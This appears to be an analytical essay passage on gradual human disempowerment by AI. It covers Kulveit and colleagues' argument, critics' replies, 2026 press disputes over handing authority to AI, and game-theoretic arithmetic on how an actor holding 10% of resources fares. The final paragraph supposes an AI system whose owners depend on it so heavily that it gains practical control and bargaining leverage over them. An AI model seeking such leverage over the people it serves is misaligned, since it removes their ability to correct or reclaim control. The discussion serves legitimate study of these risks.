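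Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how it could fail without any AI trying to seize power. They argue that economies and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because economies and states need people. Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and fairly content. If it could raise money from AI companies instead, it would have less reason to listen to citizens.

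Competition would push in the same direction. A company that lets AI systems choose its investments and suppliers may decide faster and better than one whose managers check everything. The cautious company loses business until it relaxes its checks or closes. Rich AI companies can then lobby for laws that favour further automation, which makes them richer.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may become wealthier through shares or state payments while AI systems make a growing proportion of economic decisions. In the absolute case, people can no longer afford basics such as land and energy because AI systems outbid them. Measured economic growth would be very strong in both cases.

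Critics attack different parts of this argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume both AI progress and the slow loss of human influence will continue uninterrupted. Wars, bans or a financial crash could interrupt either. Barnett doesn't dispute that people may lose influence, but he objects to the word "catastrophe" because a peaceful loss wouldn't necessarily be bad. He thinks individuals could still thrive, and that AIs with complex minds may deserve a share in shaping the future. Another reply is that owners have always had to watch their managers. Christiano thinks institutions with agendas of their own are still considerably weaker than humans in the respect that matters, and will probably remain so over the medium term.

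Evidence is scarce on both sides, since no economy has run without human labour. The American labour share has stayed close to 60%, so the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe hasn't shown up there on a large scale. A fall in that share would be one warning sign. It would be more worrying if owners would lose a lot of money by overruling the systems that manage their property.

In November 2026 a public dispute broke out over whether people should hand over decisions to AI at all. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare such systems to self-driving cars, arguing that once the cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much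 less.

Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI and suggested in a 2024 essay that AI systems might one day distribute economic resources. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they decide worse. Anthropic told Mills that Amodei has often advocated human control and that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a handover of society to AI. Dean Ball of OpenAI said that expecting a handover is very common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it.

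Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wants AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that he distinguishes between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Earlier in November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks.

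The stated positions are closer than the headlines suggest, since Amodei and Altman both want people to stay in charge and both sell systems that automate more and more work. Amodei's distinction is useful, but some tasks consist of controlling resources. A car that drives a passenger home decides very little for anyone else, while a system that divides a hospital's budget decides which patients get treated. The hospital keeps control only if its managers can understand and reverse those decisions. Kulveit and colleagues would add that a hospital may come under pressure to stop checking even if its managers and every AI company oppose handing over control.

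### What an actor with 10% ends up with

The result depends on these assumptions. For example, an actor with 10 units out of 100 gets 10% under the proportional rule but a very different share under other institutions.

| Rule | Arithmetic | Result | Where to expect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional shares | 10/100 | 10% | Courts protect property, and people can trade |
| Open conflict with one rival, *m* = 1 | 10/(10 + 21.6) | about 32% of what remains | Nobody enforces property, and extra force brings only a moderate advantage |
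| Majority vote, with two other blocs of 45% | 2 of 6 joining orders | one third of the voting power | Losers accept the result, and any two blocs can work together |
| Expropriation | 10 − 10 | nothing | The others act together, and no court or army stops them |

In the open conflict, Hirshleifer's model applies, so whatever the two sides produce goes into a common pool. The actor does best by spending all 10 units on fighting. Its rival has 90 units and does best to spend *F*, where

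10 × (90 − *F*) = *F* × (*F* + 10)

This gives *F* = √1000 − 10, or about 21.6. The remaining 68.4 units go into production, and the actor takes 10/31.6 of them, ending with 21.6 units, more than twice what it had. Its rival falls from 90 to 46.8. If the conflict is much more decisive, with *m* at 5, the actor gets only 5% of the pool and ends with 3.6 units.

In the vote, the actor is pivotal whenever it joins second, which gives it a power index of one third. If the two large blocs merged, its index would be zero. Even without a merger, it may not get a third of the budget, because coalition partners tend to share ministries in proportion to their seats.

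The same three blocs produce a different outcome if nobody can enforce a promise. Two blocs of exactly 45 can safely exclude the actor and share everything, because neither is strong enough to remove the other afterwards. If they have 46 and 44 instead, the stronger one would remove the weaker one next, so the weaker one refuses and the actor keeps its 10%. Real blocs can't measure their strength that precisely, so the actor would be unwise to rely on either result.

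An AI system may manage 10% of the world's resources through accounts that belong to other people. If the account owners can close the accounts, they can legally reduce its holdings to nothing, however well it has invested. If they depend on it so heavily that closing the accounts would ruin them, it has practical control and can bargain. A forecaster therefore has to find out whether the account owners could really take the money back before assigning the system a share.
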